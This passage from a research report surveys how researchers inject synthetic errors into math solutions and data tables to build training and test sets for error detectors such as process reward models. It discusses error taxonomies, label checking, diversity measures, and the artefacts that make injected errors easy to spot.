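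This limit applies to cue words, not to prompts in general. Ma and colleagues' linguistic rules covered the same six error types, including logic errors and missing components. Direct instructions could also cover them, such as "name a group, then add one of its members as if it were separate".

### Six types of error in FG-PRM

Direct instruction is the usual method in mathematics, typically with one prompt per error type. *FG-PRM* (Li, Luo and Du, 2024) used it to make training data for six types. Its definitions are below, illustrated with the shop problem.

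| Type | The faulty step… | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Context inconsistency | contradicts the question | "The shop sold 20 pencils" |
| Logical inconsistency | misreports an earlier step | "Since the pencils brought in £8, as step 1 found…" |
| Instruction inconsistency | doesn't do what the question asks | Gives the total takings as the answer |
| Calculation error | gets a calculation wrong | 30 × £0.20 = £8 |
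| Factual inconsistency | contradicts a known fact | "There are 120 pence in a pound" |
| Fabrication | relies on something unverifiable | "By Hartley's law of retail prices…" |

A language model first checks whether a given step can contain the intended type of error. For instance, a factual inconsistency requires a step that includes a fact about the world, not one that only multiplies two numbers. Llama-3-70B then receives a second prompt containing the problem, the correct steps so far, and an instruction to write a wrong next step. This prompt includes two worked examples with explanations, and most versions specify a subtle error that fits its context. Li and colleagues used 800 problems from each of GSM8K and MATH to produce two datasets of 12,000 samples, with equal numbers of each error type.

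The £0.60 solution doesn't clearly belong to any one of the six types. It would probably count as a calculation error, even though every calculation in it is correct, because the prompt for calculation errors also covers misapplied principles, such as using the formula for a circle's perimeter to find its area.

Li and colleagues trained six detectors, one for each error type, and used their combined scores to choose among 64 solutions to each problem. The table shows how often the chosen solution was correct when the detectors were built on the small language model LongFormer.

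| How the solution is chosen | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 88% | 48% |
| PRM trained on human step labels | 89% | 53% |
| One PRM, injected errors, labels "right" or "wrong" | 89% | 54% |
| One PRM, injected errors, type labels | 90% | 54% |
| Six PRMs, injected errors, one type each | 94% | 57% |

A single detector with type labels did hardly better than one without them. The improvement appears only with six detectors. Li and colleagues credit the fine-grained labels for it, but some of it may come from combining several models, which often helps regardless of the labels.

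The detectors were much worse at naming the type of error in each step. On injected errors made in the same way as their training data, their average F1 was 0.50, while ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) reached 0.51 without such training. This counts slightly against the view that injected errors carry marks that a detector quickly learns. If each type had an obvious mark, 12,000 examples should have been enough to learn it. The test is strict, though, because a detector loses points when it flags a faulty step as the wrong type.

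### Nine categories in PRMBench

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses the same general method to build a test rather than a training set. GPT-4o rewrote fully correct solutions from PRM800K, a large collection of solutions with human labels for each step, using a separate prompt for each category of error. The resulting 6,216 items have 83,456 step labels. Items average 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are wrong.

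The scores in the table combine performance on wrong and correct steps, and random guessing gets about 50. The PRM column is an average over 14 models.

| Category | What the detector should notice | PRMs | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | Unnecessary steps | 50.5 | 80.2 |
| Non-circular logic | Reasoning that returns to its starting point | 52.9 | 81.7 |
| Empirical soundness | A claim that contradicts an established truth | 61.5 | 84.8 |
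| Step consistency | Two steps that contradict each other | 58.1 | 85.0 |
| Domain consistency | A method that is valid elsewhere but not here | 56.3 | 81.3 |
| Confidence invariance | A false claim made with great confidence | 64.2 | 86.1 |
| Prerequisite sensitivity | A missing condition or premise | 54.4 | 81.6 |
| Deception resistance | A subtly altered statement that looks right | 59.5 | 82.1 |
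| Multi-solution consistency | Nothing, as these solutions are correct | 95.3 | 96.2 |

The £0.60 solution would fit under domain consistency, because averaging the two prices is valid when the shop sells equal numbers of each item. A prompt can therefore ask for this sort of error directly. PRMs had more trouble with domain consistency errors than with the other three categories of false or contradictory statements.

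Gemini 2.0 Thinking and o1-mini tied for the best overall model score, 68.8, while humans scored 83.8. Some PRMs approved most steps, right or wrong. ReasonEval-7B, for example, judged 95.5% of correct steps correctly but only 21.2% of wrong ones. GPT-4o caught only 58.2% of the wrong steps, although it had written them itself when prompted.

Some of the low scores are due to what the benchmark counts as an error. In one redundancy item, the solver converts 1,000,000 lire to $1,250 and repeats two of the calculations as a check. The repeated steps are correct, like those in Chi and Wang's data, but a PRM that approves them loses points.

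Reusing PRM800K causes a different problem, because models trained on it may have seen the original solutions. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) leaves such models out of its *PRMBench* comparison for this reason. The one PRM in the benchmark's results with PRM800K in its name scored 52.0, which gives little sign that any such exposure helped it.

A high score is also weak evidence that a PRM is useful for choosing solutions. Song and colleagues had seven PRMs pick the best of eight solutions, and found practically no relation between the PRMs' ranking on this task and their ranking by score (a rank correlation of −0.05). However, the seven PRMs picked a correct solution almost equally often, between 72.7% and 75.1% of the time on average, so their ranking on this task may be mostly noise.

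Benchmark builders keep introducing new error categories. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists both *PRMBench* and Socratic-PRMBench, the latter of which sorts nearly 3,000 flawed solutions into its own six patterns.

### Keeping errors plausible and easy to locate

The prompts in *CAP-CoT* show how builders try to keep a model from writing nonsense. Chen and colleagues use flawed solutions to improve the prompt of a model that solves problems, not to train a detector. One copy of the model, the solver, answers a question. Another copy, the challenger, writes a deliberately wrong solution. A third copy compares the two and suggests changes to the solver's instructions.

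The challenger starts with four families of error. The illustrations again use the shop problem.

| Family | Definition | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Jump | Leaves out a necessary step or check | Goes straight from the two prices to £0.60 |
| Confusion | Uses a related but incorrect concept, quantity or condition | Treats the mean of the two prices as the average per item |
| Fuzzy | Hides a gap behind vague language | "The prices balance out, so the average is around £0.60" |
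| Wrapper | Surrounds a wrong step with fluent explanation | Explains averages at length, then divides by 2 instead of 40 |

One of their examples of confusion is nearly identical to the £0.60 solution. Alice drives 100 miles at 50 mph and 100 miles at 25 mph, and the challenger gives her average speed as (50 + 25)/2 = 37.5 mph. The correct answer is 200 miles in 6 hours, or about 33.3 mph. The challenger's arithmetic is right, but its method doesn't account for the slower half taking twice as long.

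The prompt tells the challenger to imitate the style of a correct solution, introduce only the specified flaw, keep everything else coherent, and reach a wrong final answer. The first round uses one or two families at a time, because Chen and colleagues think more would make it hard to tell which flaw caused the wrong answer. They also say that obvious nonsense teaches the solver little, but a flawed solution too close to the solver's own doesn't reveal a new weakness.

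On MATH, the solver's accuracy was 82.5% alone, 83.8% with feedback on its own solutions, and 87.2% when the feedback also drew on the challenger's solutions. When the challenger started with one family instead of four, accuracy was between 86.5% and 86.9%. This small difference is weak evidence that variety hardly matters, because the challenger's instructions change after each round and it didn't stay with the family it started with.

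The challenger's solutions may not always have been wrong. The prompt tells the challenger to give an answer different from the true one, but none of the models has access to the true answer. This may be tolerable in *CAP-CoT*, which aims to find general advice for a solver, because an occasional correct solution only wastes a comparison. In a detector's training data, the same solution would be wrongly labeled as an error.

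### How prompted errors go wrong

A model prompted to make an error may not make one. Li and colleagues give an example in which a problem defines a ∗ b as aᵇ + b and asks for (1 ∗ 2) ∗ 3. They asked Llama for a logical inconsistency, but it correctly wrote that 1 ∗ 2 = 3 and that 3 ∗ 3 is therefore 3³ + 3 = 30. A detector trained on this sample would learn to reject sound reasoning.

When a model is prompted to insert an error, its output may mention the error. One item in *PRMBench* ends with the sentence "Therefore, the mistake didn't change the value of x." Wu and colleagues also found such mentions in the output of prompted models. A detector trained on this text could learn to react to the word "mistake" without following the mathematics.

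**The model makes several errors, or spreads one over many steps.** The same item asks for a product of cosines, which the solver correctly turns into a product of squared sines. Step 8 proposes the formula for a *sum* of sines, which doesn't help. Song and colleagues mark steps 8 to 15 as wrong, but the formula in step 9 is a true identity, and steps 10 and 11 apply it correctly. The first false equation is in step 12, and step 15 gives the correct answer, 1/8, without justifying it. Gemini 2.0 Thinking gave step 9 its highest score, which counts as a missed error even though the step contains nothing false.

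**The error is implausible.** In a problem about a pyramid with a triangular base, Llama wrote that since the base "is a shape, we can assume it's a circle". Li and colleagues class this as a failure. Another step changes the formula for the cross product of two vectors because of "the recent discovery of the 'Chrono Vector' by Dr. Sophia Patel", but they count it as a success. It meets the definition of a fabrication, but few models would write it when trying to solve the problem correctly.

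A model can also make a real error of a different type than the prompt requested. When asked to make a calculation error in solving |−x + 3| = 7, Llama wrote −x = 7 − 9 = −2. The subtraction is right, but the 9 should be a 3. Labeling this step a calculation error would be adequate for training a detector that only separates right from wrong steps, but it would mislead one that is supposed to recognize calculation errors.

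### Checking the labels, and what the checks remove

Two of these projects measured how often their prompts worked.

| | Li and colleagues | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample checked by hand | 50 per type, 300 in total | 10% of the items |
| Requirements | Right type, plausible, fits the problem's logic | Could really happen, wrong, right type |
| Passed | 88% to 100% depending on type, 94% on average | Over 92% |

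Li and colleagues' rate was lowest for context inconsistencies and highest for fabrications, which are presumably the easiest to invent. These rates are rough because there were only 50 samples per type. A result of 88% is compatible with a true rate between about 76% and 94%.

The standard also seems to have been lenient. In one of the successful instruction inconsistencies, the supposedly wrong step calculates the area of a right triangle with sides 5, 12 and 13 as ½ × 5 × 12 = 30. The calculation is correct, and the reference solution needs the same area three steps later, so at worst the step comes too early. If checkers passed samples like this, the share of real errors may be lower than 94%.

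Checking a sample gives an estimate of how many items in a dataset are faulty but leaves most of the faulty ones unidentified. At a fault rate of nearly 8%, *PRMBench* would have almost 500 faulty items among its 6,216. Human annotators can check every item, as they did for *MathDebugger*, but this gives up much of the saving that made injection attractive.

Automatic filters are cheaper, but each one also removes some good samples:

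- **Checking the final answer.** A builder can keep only solutions whose answer is wrong. This removes most samples without an error, but also every faulty solution that reaches the right answer. In one of Llama's successful errors, the solver miscopies x⁷ as x⁵ and x⁵ as x³ before substituting x = −1. Any odd power of −1 is −1, so the answer doesn't change. Such errors are common on hard problems, as the *ProcessBench* annotators found.
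- **Checking the format.** Song and colleagues discard outputs that don't have the required structure. This catches garbled responses, but a well-formatted solution can still be correct.
- **Checking that the error is possible.** The first stage of *FG-PRM* avoids asking for a factual error where there are no facts. It also means that factual errors appear only in steps that already mention a fact, whereas a model solving a problem can bring in a false fact anywhere.
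- **Searching for telltale words.** Deleting solutions that contain "mistake" removes announced errors. It also removes solutions in which a solver notices one slip, corrects it and then makes another.

A builder can also have a second language model confirm that each sample contains an error. The errors this model misses, and so discards, are the ones most worth keeping. Suppose a model writes 500 crude errors and 500 subtle ones, and the checking model recognizes 95% of the crude errors and 60% of the subtle ones. The filter keeps 475 crude errors and 300 subtle ones, so the subtle share falls from 50% to 39%. Filtering therefore makes the labels more reliable but the dataset easier. Giving the checking model a reference solution to compare with each sample should help, because it then has less to work out.

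## Diversity: which errors the injected sets leave out

The diversity that Zou and colleagues find lacking in static errors can mean at least three things:

- *Type count* is the number of kinds of error that the builders name, such as the eleven in Chi and Wang's logic puzzles.
- *Coverage* is the share of real errors that the builders' method could have produced at all. A program that only alters products covers the £0.45 solution to the shop problem but not the £0.60 one.
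- *Match* is how closely the frequencies of the injected errors agree with those of real errors in the same context. Suppose sign mistakes make up 10% of both. If students make them mostly when a minus sign stands before a bracket, and the program scatters them everywhere, the match is still poor.

A dataset can do well on one of these and badly on the next.

### The effective number of types

A plain type count treats a type with one example like a type with thousands. The effective number of types corrects for this. If pᵢ is the share of type i, then

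H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, and the effective number is exp(H).

H is the entropy of the error types' shares. With k equally common types, exp(H) equals k. If three types make up 80%, 10% and 10% of the errors, H is about 0.64 and exp(H) is about 1.9, so the set is roughly as varied as one with two equally common types.

The table below gives effective numbers calculated from published shares. Three of its sources have not appeared earlier in this report. *FormalRx* (2026) synthesizes errors in the translation of mathematics into a formal language. Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, sorted a language model's wrong answers by hand. *ComBench* (2026) classifies failed proofs in olympiad combinatorics.

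| Dataset | Origin of the errors | Named types | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | Injected by rule | 5 | 5.0 |
| *FG-PRM* | Injected by prompt | 6 | 6.0 |
| *FormalRx* | Synthesized | 28 | 17 to 21 |
| Wrong answers in *MathClean* | Honest attempts | 3 | 2.6 |
| Yoshida and colleagues | Honest attempts | 20 | 15 |
| *ComBench*, without formatting failures | Honest attempts | 7 | 4.6 |

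(The range for *FormalRx* comes from treating its 18 rarest types, which together make up 31% of the errors, as either evenly spread or as uneven as the other figures allow.)

Injected sets do well on this measure because their builders can make every type equally common. But the effective number depends heavily on how finely the errors are divided. Yoshida and colleagues also sort their 20 types into five broad groups, which lowers the effective number for the same errors from 15 to 4. Types can also overlap. *Error Classification of Large Language Models on Math Word Problems* (2025) lists "Misunderstanding of problem requirements" and "Misinterpretation of what the problem is asking for" as separate types. Effective numbers are therefore comparable only when the same list of types applies to both sets.

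A high effective number also doesn't mean that coverage is good. The five types in Goel and colleagues' data are perfectly balanced, but each changes a value in a templated arithmetic problem. *FormalRx* has at least 58 examples of each of its 28 types, which shows only that its generator can produce the types its builders thought of. The paper, however, takes these counts as confirmation that its list covers the full spectrum of real errors.

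High coverage is possible in a narrow task. Wu and colleagues' program could produce nearly all the calculation errors that their model made in long multiplication, although training on them still didn't teach the model to correct itself. In contrast, *DataTrace* (2026), which tests language models on finding the causes of faults in data pipelines, found no overlap between the families of its injected faults and those of ten real incidents (a total variation distance of 1, the maximum). The real incidents were almost all logic mistakes that produced no visible symptom, while the injected faults included many structural ones. Ten incidents is a very small sample, but a complete lack of overlap is hard to explain by chance alone.

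### What models get wrong when they try

To judge coverage and match, we need counts of natural errors. Yoshida and colleagues ran Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a language model from 2024, on the 5,000 test problems of MATH, and read through 583 solutions with wrong answers. Some solutions contained more than one type of error. These were the most common types:

| Type of error | Count |
|---|---|
| Applying a theorem whose conditions don't hold, or mishandling its conclusion | 77 |
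| Misreading a figure, table or graph | 69 |
| Getting a numerical calculation wrong | 61 |
| Drawing a conclusion that doesn't follow | 57 |
| Ignoring a condition in the problem | 53 |
| Mishandling algebra | 39 |
| Choosing the wrong final answer from those derived | 38 |

Rule-based injection mainly produces calculation errors, but these appear in only about one wrong solution in ten. Arithmetic, algebra and counting mistakes together account for 23%.

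This is one model on one benchmark, but *LEMMA* (2025) reports something similar for several models. The most common errors were misinterpreted questions, confused formulas and calculation errors, in fairly consistent proportions across models. But more of the errors were nonsensical at higher sampling temperatures, which make a model's choice of words more random.

Proofs contain different kinds of errors. In *ComBench*, 41% of failed proofs lack the core mechanism and 20% address the wrong mathematical target, while calculation errors have no separate category. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) collected models' genuine attempts at proofs and used Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to find the first failing step in each. The most common failure was an unjustified assumption, at 21% before filtering. This share is rough, because a second model reviewed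 30 of the failing steps and rated 13 of them as sound.

A fixed dataset therefore has no single correct mix of errors to match. A mix that suits MATH answers would be badly wrong for olympiad proofs.

Even if a dataset's builder knows the right mix of error types, prompting may not produce it. *VersaPRM* (2025) produced 73,829 wrong steps by giving a language model two error types, drawn at random from a list of five, and having it choose one. This encourages variety, but the model may still choose some types more often than others. If it ranked the five types in a fixed order and always chose the higher-ranked of the two, their shares would be 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 0%. One type would be missing, and the effective number of types would be 3.6 instead of 5.

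### Six errors that injection tends to miss

The six errors below occur in honest work but are rare in many injected sets.

| Error | Problem | Faulty solution | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading the problem | A ticket costs £8, a third less than last year. What did it cost then? | A third of £8 is £2.67, so £10.67 | £12 |
| Using a theorem whose conditions don't hold | Is x + 1/x at least 2 for every x except 0? | Yes, because the mean of two numbers is never less than the square root of their product | No, x = −1 gives −2 |
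| Omitting a case or a step | Solve x² = 3x | Divide by x, so x = 3 | x = 3 or x = 0 |
| A wrong step that gives the right answer | Simplify 16/64 | Cancel the two sixes to get 1/4 | 1/4 |
| An assumption that fails only later | Positive whole numbers a and b add up to 5. What is the largest a²b? | Assume a ≤ b. The pairs are (1, 4) and (2, 3), which give 4 and 12, so 12 | 18, from a = 3 and b = 2 |
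| Errors that interact | Rain has a 60% chance on each of two independent days. How likely is rain on at least one? | 60% + 60% = 120%, but a probability can't exceed 100%, so 100% | 84% |

Better injection could supply misreadings. Programs tend to miss them because they edit steps of the solution, and no single step of a misreading is wrong in itself. The ticket solution, for example, correctly answers a different question. A program could therefore create this error by changing the question to "A ticket costs £8. Last year it cost a third more", having a model solve it correctly, and attaching the solution to the original question. *FG-PRM* and *VersaPRM* instead prompt a model for misreadings directly.

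Editing the question can also produce misapplied theorems. A correct solution uses a theorem only where its conditions hold, so changing a number in the solution rarely produces this error. But a builder can take a correct proof about positive numbers and delete the word "positive" from the question, so that a theorem used in the proof may no longer apply. This error is worth including because it was the most common type in Yoshida and colleagues' count, and *AdvancedMathBench* includes it among its examples of fatal errors in proofs.

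People can also inject such errors by hand. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) made 48 faulty proofs by adding subtle flaws, including lemmas applied without justification, to correct proofs for the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They then gave a language model a marking scheme and one human example and had it do the same, criticizing and revising its own work. When experts graded 50 of the model's proofs on a scale from 0 to 7, about 83% of the grades were within one point of the intended grade. This shows that a guided model can control how serious its errors are, but not that it produces the right range of error types.

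Wrong steps that lead to right answers are easy to generate by rule. For example, a program can cancel a digit shared by the numerator and denominator in every fraction with two-digit numbers, then keep the cases where the result is correct, such as 19/95 = 1/5. Injected datasets lack such errors mainly because builders who check the final answer filter them out.

Injection can reproduce only some omissions. If a solution lists its cases, a program can delete one. But deleting a step may leave an argument that a lenient marker would accept, as with the missing facts in Chi and Wang's data, and it isn't obvious which remaining step to label as wrong. It is also hard to imitate a proof by someone who never had the central idea. Injection starts from a correct proof, so removing the idea leaves a gap in an otherwise good argument, whereas someone without the idea usually builds the whole proof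 around something else. In *ComBench*, proofs without the core mechanism were ten times as common as incomplete case analyses.

Assumptions that fail only in a later step are harder to inject. Assuming a ≤ b is harmless while the solution uses only a + b, which stays the same when a and b are swapped. It causes a problem only when a term like a²b appears, which does change. A method like *FG-PRM*'s, which writes one wrong step after a series of correct ones, cannot plan an assumption that fails later. A program would have to identify which later steps change when a and b are swapped. Two annotators might also disagree about whether the first error is the assumption or its later use, so the builder would lose the certain label that makes injection attractive.

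Interacting errors are hard to inject for a similar reason. Builders usually inject one error per solution so that they can be sure of the label. They could inject two, but errors chosen independently rarely interact as they do in the rain example, where the solver makes the second error only to repair an impossible result from the first. Even 20 error types give 190 possible pairs of different types. This gap may matter less than the others, at least for short solutions. Yoshida and colleagues assigned 634 labels to 583 solutions, so at most 51 solutions, or 9%, had more than one type of error.

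### Rules, prompts and real errors in tables

The most direct comparison of injected and real errors comes from tabular data. *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares three error generators: BART, a program that injects errors by predefined rules; GPT-3.5 Turbo, without fine-tuning; and TableEG, the paper's own model. TableEG is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on real, labeled errors from 12 datasets. It receives part of a clean table and an instruction, and returns a cell and a wrong value for it.

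BART might change the film title "Forrest Gump" to "Forrest GumX", whereas TableEG might replace it with the title of another film. According to Liu and colleagues, BART can't generate some real errors. One flight dataset has "Not available" as an arrival time, which BART can't produce because it treats every error as a broken constraint.

They used three measures of similarity to real errors:

- *Similarity of changes* represents the change from a correct to a wrong value as a vector. It compares each generated change with the changes in the 20 most similar real cases, and keeps the best match.
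- *Column overlap* divides the smaller by the larger of the real and generated shares of errors in each column, then averages over the columns. If a column has 20% of the real errors and 10% of the generated ones, it contributes 0.5.
- *Type divergence* (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how much the proportions of missing values, outliers and other types differ. Lower is better.

| Measure | TableEG | GPT-3.5 Turbo | BART |
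|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of changes, average over datasets | 77.8 | 50.5 | 49.4 |
| Column overlap, Flights | 82.3 | 44.7 | 34.7 |
| Column overlap, Beers | 40.4 | 5.0 | 16.0 |
| Type divergence, Flights | 8.0 | 20.4 | 42.0 |
| Type divergence, Beers | 28.8 | 60.8 | 55.9 |

These measures probably overstate TableEG's lead somewhat. The first uses vectors from TableEG's own internal layers. The other two cover only Flights and Beers, and TableEG had trained on errors from both. It also accepts the desired mix of error types as a setting, which may explain part of its low divergence. On two datasets it hadn't seen, it still led on similarity of changes, but by a smaller margin.

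The comparison between untuned GPT-3.5 and the rule-based BART doesn't have these problems, and its result is more surprising. Their changes were about equally similar to real ones. GPT-3.5 had the better proportions on Flights, and BART did on Beers. So switching from rules to an untuned language model didn't reliably make the errors more realistic. Training on real errors did, but it requires labeled real errors, which injection was supposed to make unnecessary.

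Liu and colleagues also ran existing detectors on TableEG's errors and on real ones, and concluded that performance was closely aligned. The results for Raha, the best of the detectors, only partly support this. Its F1 scores on generated and real errors were similar for Flights (0.88 and 0.81) and a film dataset (0.87 and 0.92). But the generated errors were clearly easier to detect in company records (0.96 and 0.84) and a marketing survey (0.59 and 0.36).

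### The right frequencies in the wrong context

Masanti, Witschel and Riesen (2026), in *Enhancing language models with boosting and targeted fine-tuning for real-word error detection*, tried to match their injected errors to real ones. A real-word error is a correctly spelled word that is wrong in its sentence, like "their" for "there". They took about 50,000 documents from a Swiss proofreading agency and extracted pairs of wrong and corrected words from the German ones. One pair is "Morgen" (morning) and "morgen" (tomorrow). They then replaced correct words in Wikipedia with the wrong ones, keeping each pair's frequency as close as possible to its frequency in the documents.

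Every injected word swap was one that a real writer had made, and the proportions were roughly right. But the program swapped words regardless of the surrounding sentence. The table shows how well a small language model, mBERT, detected errors after training on this data. "Targeted" refers to extra training described below.

| Type of error | Recall, injected errors | Recall, real errors | Recall, real errors, targeted | Precision, real errors, before and after |
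|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical case | 95% | 69% | 75% | 85%, 80% |
| Verb form | 97% | 92% | 92% | 90%, 89% |
| Capitalization | 96% | 71% | 81% | 78%, 71% |
| All three together | 92% | 63% | 77% | 79%, 70% |

Some of the drop from injected to real errors may come from the difference between Wikipedia and business documents. To find other causes, Masanti and colleagues examined 150 errors that the model had missed, 50 of each type, and sorted them into patterns. They judged that they could reliably inject the patterns behind 83 of the 150, so as a rough estimate, better rules could cover a little over half of what the first set missed. The remaining patterns were too rare or too impractical to generate.

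They wrote ten new injection rules for these patterns and trained the model further. One rule capitalized lowercase words after colons. In German, the first word after a colon is capitalized if a full sentence follows, and otherwise usually only if it is a noun.

Recall improved for two of the three types, but precision fell for all three, and the model began to flag correct capitals after colons. This was probably because the rule only turned lowercase letters into capitals, so the model learned to treat a capital after a colon as a sign of an error without checking whether a full sentence followed. The new rule improved coverage, but the injected errors were still a poor match for real errors in context.

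### Can a detector generalize from a few types?

Low diversity would hardly matter if a detector trained on a few types of error could learn to recognize any other, and some evidence suggests that detectors can generalize in this way. Goel and colleagues' probes recognized a type of injected error that they hadn't seen in training, and training on Chi and Wang's logic errors helped a little with mathematics. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) found that training detectors on formal reasoning tasks improved their performance on informal ones. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) reports that its method, developed on artificially corrupted reasoning, still outperformed a baseline on errors that a model made naturally.

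How well a detector transfers between error types seems to depend on what the types have in common. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) trains a classifier to recognize errors from a model's internal computations. After training only on synthetic arithmetic, the classifier scored 57 on the grade-school word problems of GSM8K, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, and a simple baseline did better. Performance recovered when the training data combined errors from three sources.

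*SAFE* (2026) supplemented injected errors with real failures rather than more error categories. It trained a detector for multi-step reasoning questions, first on injected errors alone and then with hard cases that the builders had collected after analyzing the detector's weaknesses. The added cases raised performance by 2.9 percentage points on average, and by 4.2 points on the most difficult benchmark. *SAFE* concludes that injected errors aren't sufficient by themselves. But the gain is modest, and some of it may come from having more training data, so the detector seems to have learned most of what it needed for this task from the injected errors.

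## Stealth and the marks that injection leaves

Besides lacking diversity, static errors are less stealthy, according to Zou and colleagues. The stealth of a set of errors is the share that a given detector misses, or 1 minus the detector's recall. If a detector flags 80 of 100 errors, their stealth for that detector is 20%.

This figure means little without the detector's false-alarm rate, because a detector that approves everything misses all the errors and one that rejects everything catches them all. The figure also means nothing unless the detector is named, as the two wrong solutions to the shop problem show.

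| Detector | £0.45 solution | £0.60 solution |
|---|---|---|
| A program that redoes every calculation | Caught | Missed |
| A reader who checks the method but trusts the arithmetic | Missed | Caught |
| A program that compares the answer with £0.40 | Caught | Caught |

### Small, plausible or hard to correct

A small edit can be easy to detect. The program that redoes every calculation catches the one-digit change in the £0.45 solution but misses the error in the £0.60 solution, which replaces the whole method and still reads well.

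An error can look plausible to people and still be easy for a detector to catch. Few readers would question 347 × 29 = 10,073, but a calculator immediately shows that the product is 10,063. Detectors can also miss errors that a person could easily find by looking up the fact. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) sorted factual questions by how often the names in the question and the answer occur together. For names that often occur together, language models were more confident and more consistent even when they were wrong, and every detector tested did worse. In the group with the most frequent pairings, most detectors were barely better than guessing.

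A stealthy error can still be easy to correct. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) found that language models generally struggled to find mistakes but could often correct them once told where the mistakes were.

Singh, Nambi and Vineet (2025) report the opposite case in *Exposing the Achilles’ Heel*. They gave GPT-4o wrong solutions to questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. It flagged nearly all of them, but reached the right answer in only 42% of those. Zou and colleagues measure stealth by how often models fail to *correct* an error, so by their measure these errors would look stealthy even though GPT-4o had detected them.

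### Marks that reveal an injected error

An artefact, or mark, is a feature left by the way an error was made that makes it possible to spot the error without understanding it. The most common kinds are below, with examples from the shop problem.

| Mark | How it arises | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction with a later line | A program changes one number but not the numbers that depend on it | Step 1 gives £8, but step 3 uses £6 |
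| Admission | A model describes what the prompt told it to do | "Here we wrongly ignore the quantities" |
| Change of style | A model writes only the wrong step | Two bare calculations, then a chatty paragraph about averages |
| Difference in length | A model pads its wrong answers | Wrong solutions are twice as long as correct ones |
| Stock phrase | A model repeats its favourite way of going wrong | "Split evenly" appears in most wrong solutions |
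| Fixed position | The builder always edits the same step | The error is always in step 1 |

Injecting errors at a fixed position helps a detector locate them rather than recognise them. If every wrong solution in the training data goes wrong in step 1, a detector that has classified a solution as wrong can output "step 1" without further analysis.

Builders often try to use the prompt to stop the injecting model from admitting that it added an error. *Aegis* (2025), which injects errors into the work of teams of AI agents, tells the model not to reveal the injection and to make the change subtle enough to pass an initial review. But the prompt also requires the task to fail, which favours errors with large consequences, and these may be easier to notice.

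Length can be a very strong mark. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) examined 15,443 pairs of answers to questions about financial filings, one faithful and one hallucinated. The hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35. The shortest hallucinated answer had 28 words, while half of the faithful answers had 25 or fewer. A program that flags every answer of 28 words or more would therefore catch all the hallucinations and correctly pass at least half of the faithful answers, for an accuracy of at least 75% from length alone. Checking whether an answer contains a digit would give only 52%.

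Stock phrases can be just as revealing. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) had language models write examples for natural language inference. In this task, a classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. When writing contradictions, GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, in a training set with roughly 45,000 contradictions. The phrase works as a contradiction of a premise about hikers, but a classifier can learn to associate it with contradiction and ignore the premise.

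Many of the words that gave away the injected errors came from the prompt. This is a concern for anyone who injects errors with a prompt that contains worked examples, as Li and colleagues did for *FG-PRM*.

### What a mark does to a test score

If a mark appears in 70% of injected errors and 2% of correct items, a detector that checks only for this mark will flag 70 errors and 2 correct items on a test with 100 of each. It classifies 70 + 98 = 168 of the 200 items correctly, an accuracy of 84%.

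Now replace the injected errors with 100 real ones, which carry the mark only 2% of the time. The detector flags 2 errors and 2 correct items, so it is right about 2 + 98 = 100 of 200, or 50%. A coin would do as well. In general, if the mark appears in a share e of errors and a share c of correct items, accuracy on a balanced test is

½ + (e − c)/2

The formula contains nothing about mathematics, language or whatever else the detector is supposed to judge.

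Real detectors probably rely partly on marks and partly on understanding, and this mixture is harder to notice than reliance on marks alone. Suppose a better detector also recognises 40% of the unmarked errors by understanding them, with no extra false alarms. It catches 82 of the 100 injected errors but only about 41 of the real ones, and its accuracy falls from 90% to about 70%. Someone who saw only the 90% couldn't tell how much of it came from the mark.

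Proebsting and Poliak's results resemble this calculation. They trained classifiers on the hypothesis alone, which should make the task nearly impossible. The table shows the accuracy of two of these classifiers, compared with about 33% for guessing.

| Source of the training data | Tested on human-written data | Tested on GPT-4's data |
|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 88% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 96% |

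The classifier trained on GPT-4's data lost 31 points when the test sentences came from people. It still beat guessing, because people leave some of the same marks. More surprisingly, the classifier trained on people's data (top row) did better on GPT-4's sentences than on people's own. GPT-4 seems to reproduce human habits in exaggerated form.

The marks that injection leaves make an error easier to detect only for a detector that has learned them. A model that was not trained on the dataset can therefore miss an injected error that a model trained on it detects easily. Dataset builders often measure stealth with a model that was not trained on the dataset, but this does not show whether training on it teaches a detector anything useful.

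### MWP-MISTAKE: injected errors beside those of smaller models

Singh and colleagues built MWP-MISTAKE, a dataset that allows a direct comparison of stealth. It contains 535 correct solutions to math problems, 3,210 solutions that a program altered by rule, and 1,216 wrong solutions that three small language models produced when asked to solve the problems. Five volunteers checked that the models' solutions contained mistakes.

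The program applied six rules to each correct solution. It swapped numbers, replaced numbers with random ones, swapped operators, inserted an unrelated step, reordered the steps, or deleted a step.

GPT-4o scored an average F1 of 0.80 on the rule-made part and 0.94 on the small models' errors. Singh and colleagues conclude that rule-made errors are harder to detect. They argue that a small model's mistake spreads over several steps and forms a recognisable pattern, whereas a rule changes a single step. If so, the injected errors would be the stealthier ones, contrary to the usual complaint.

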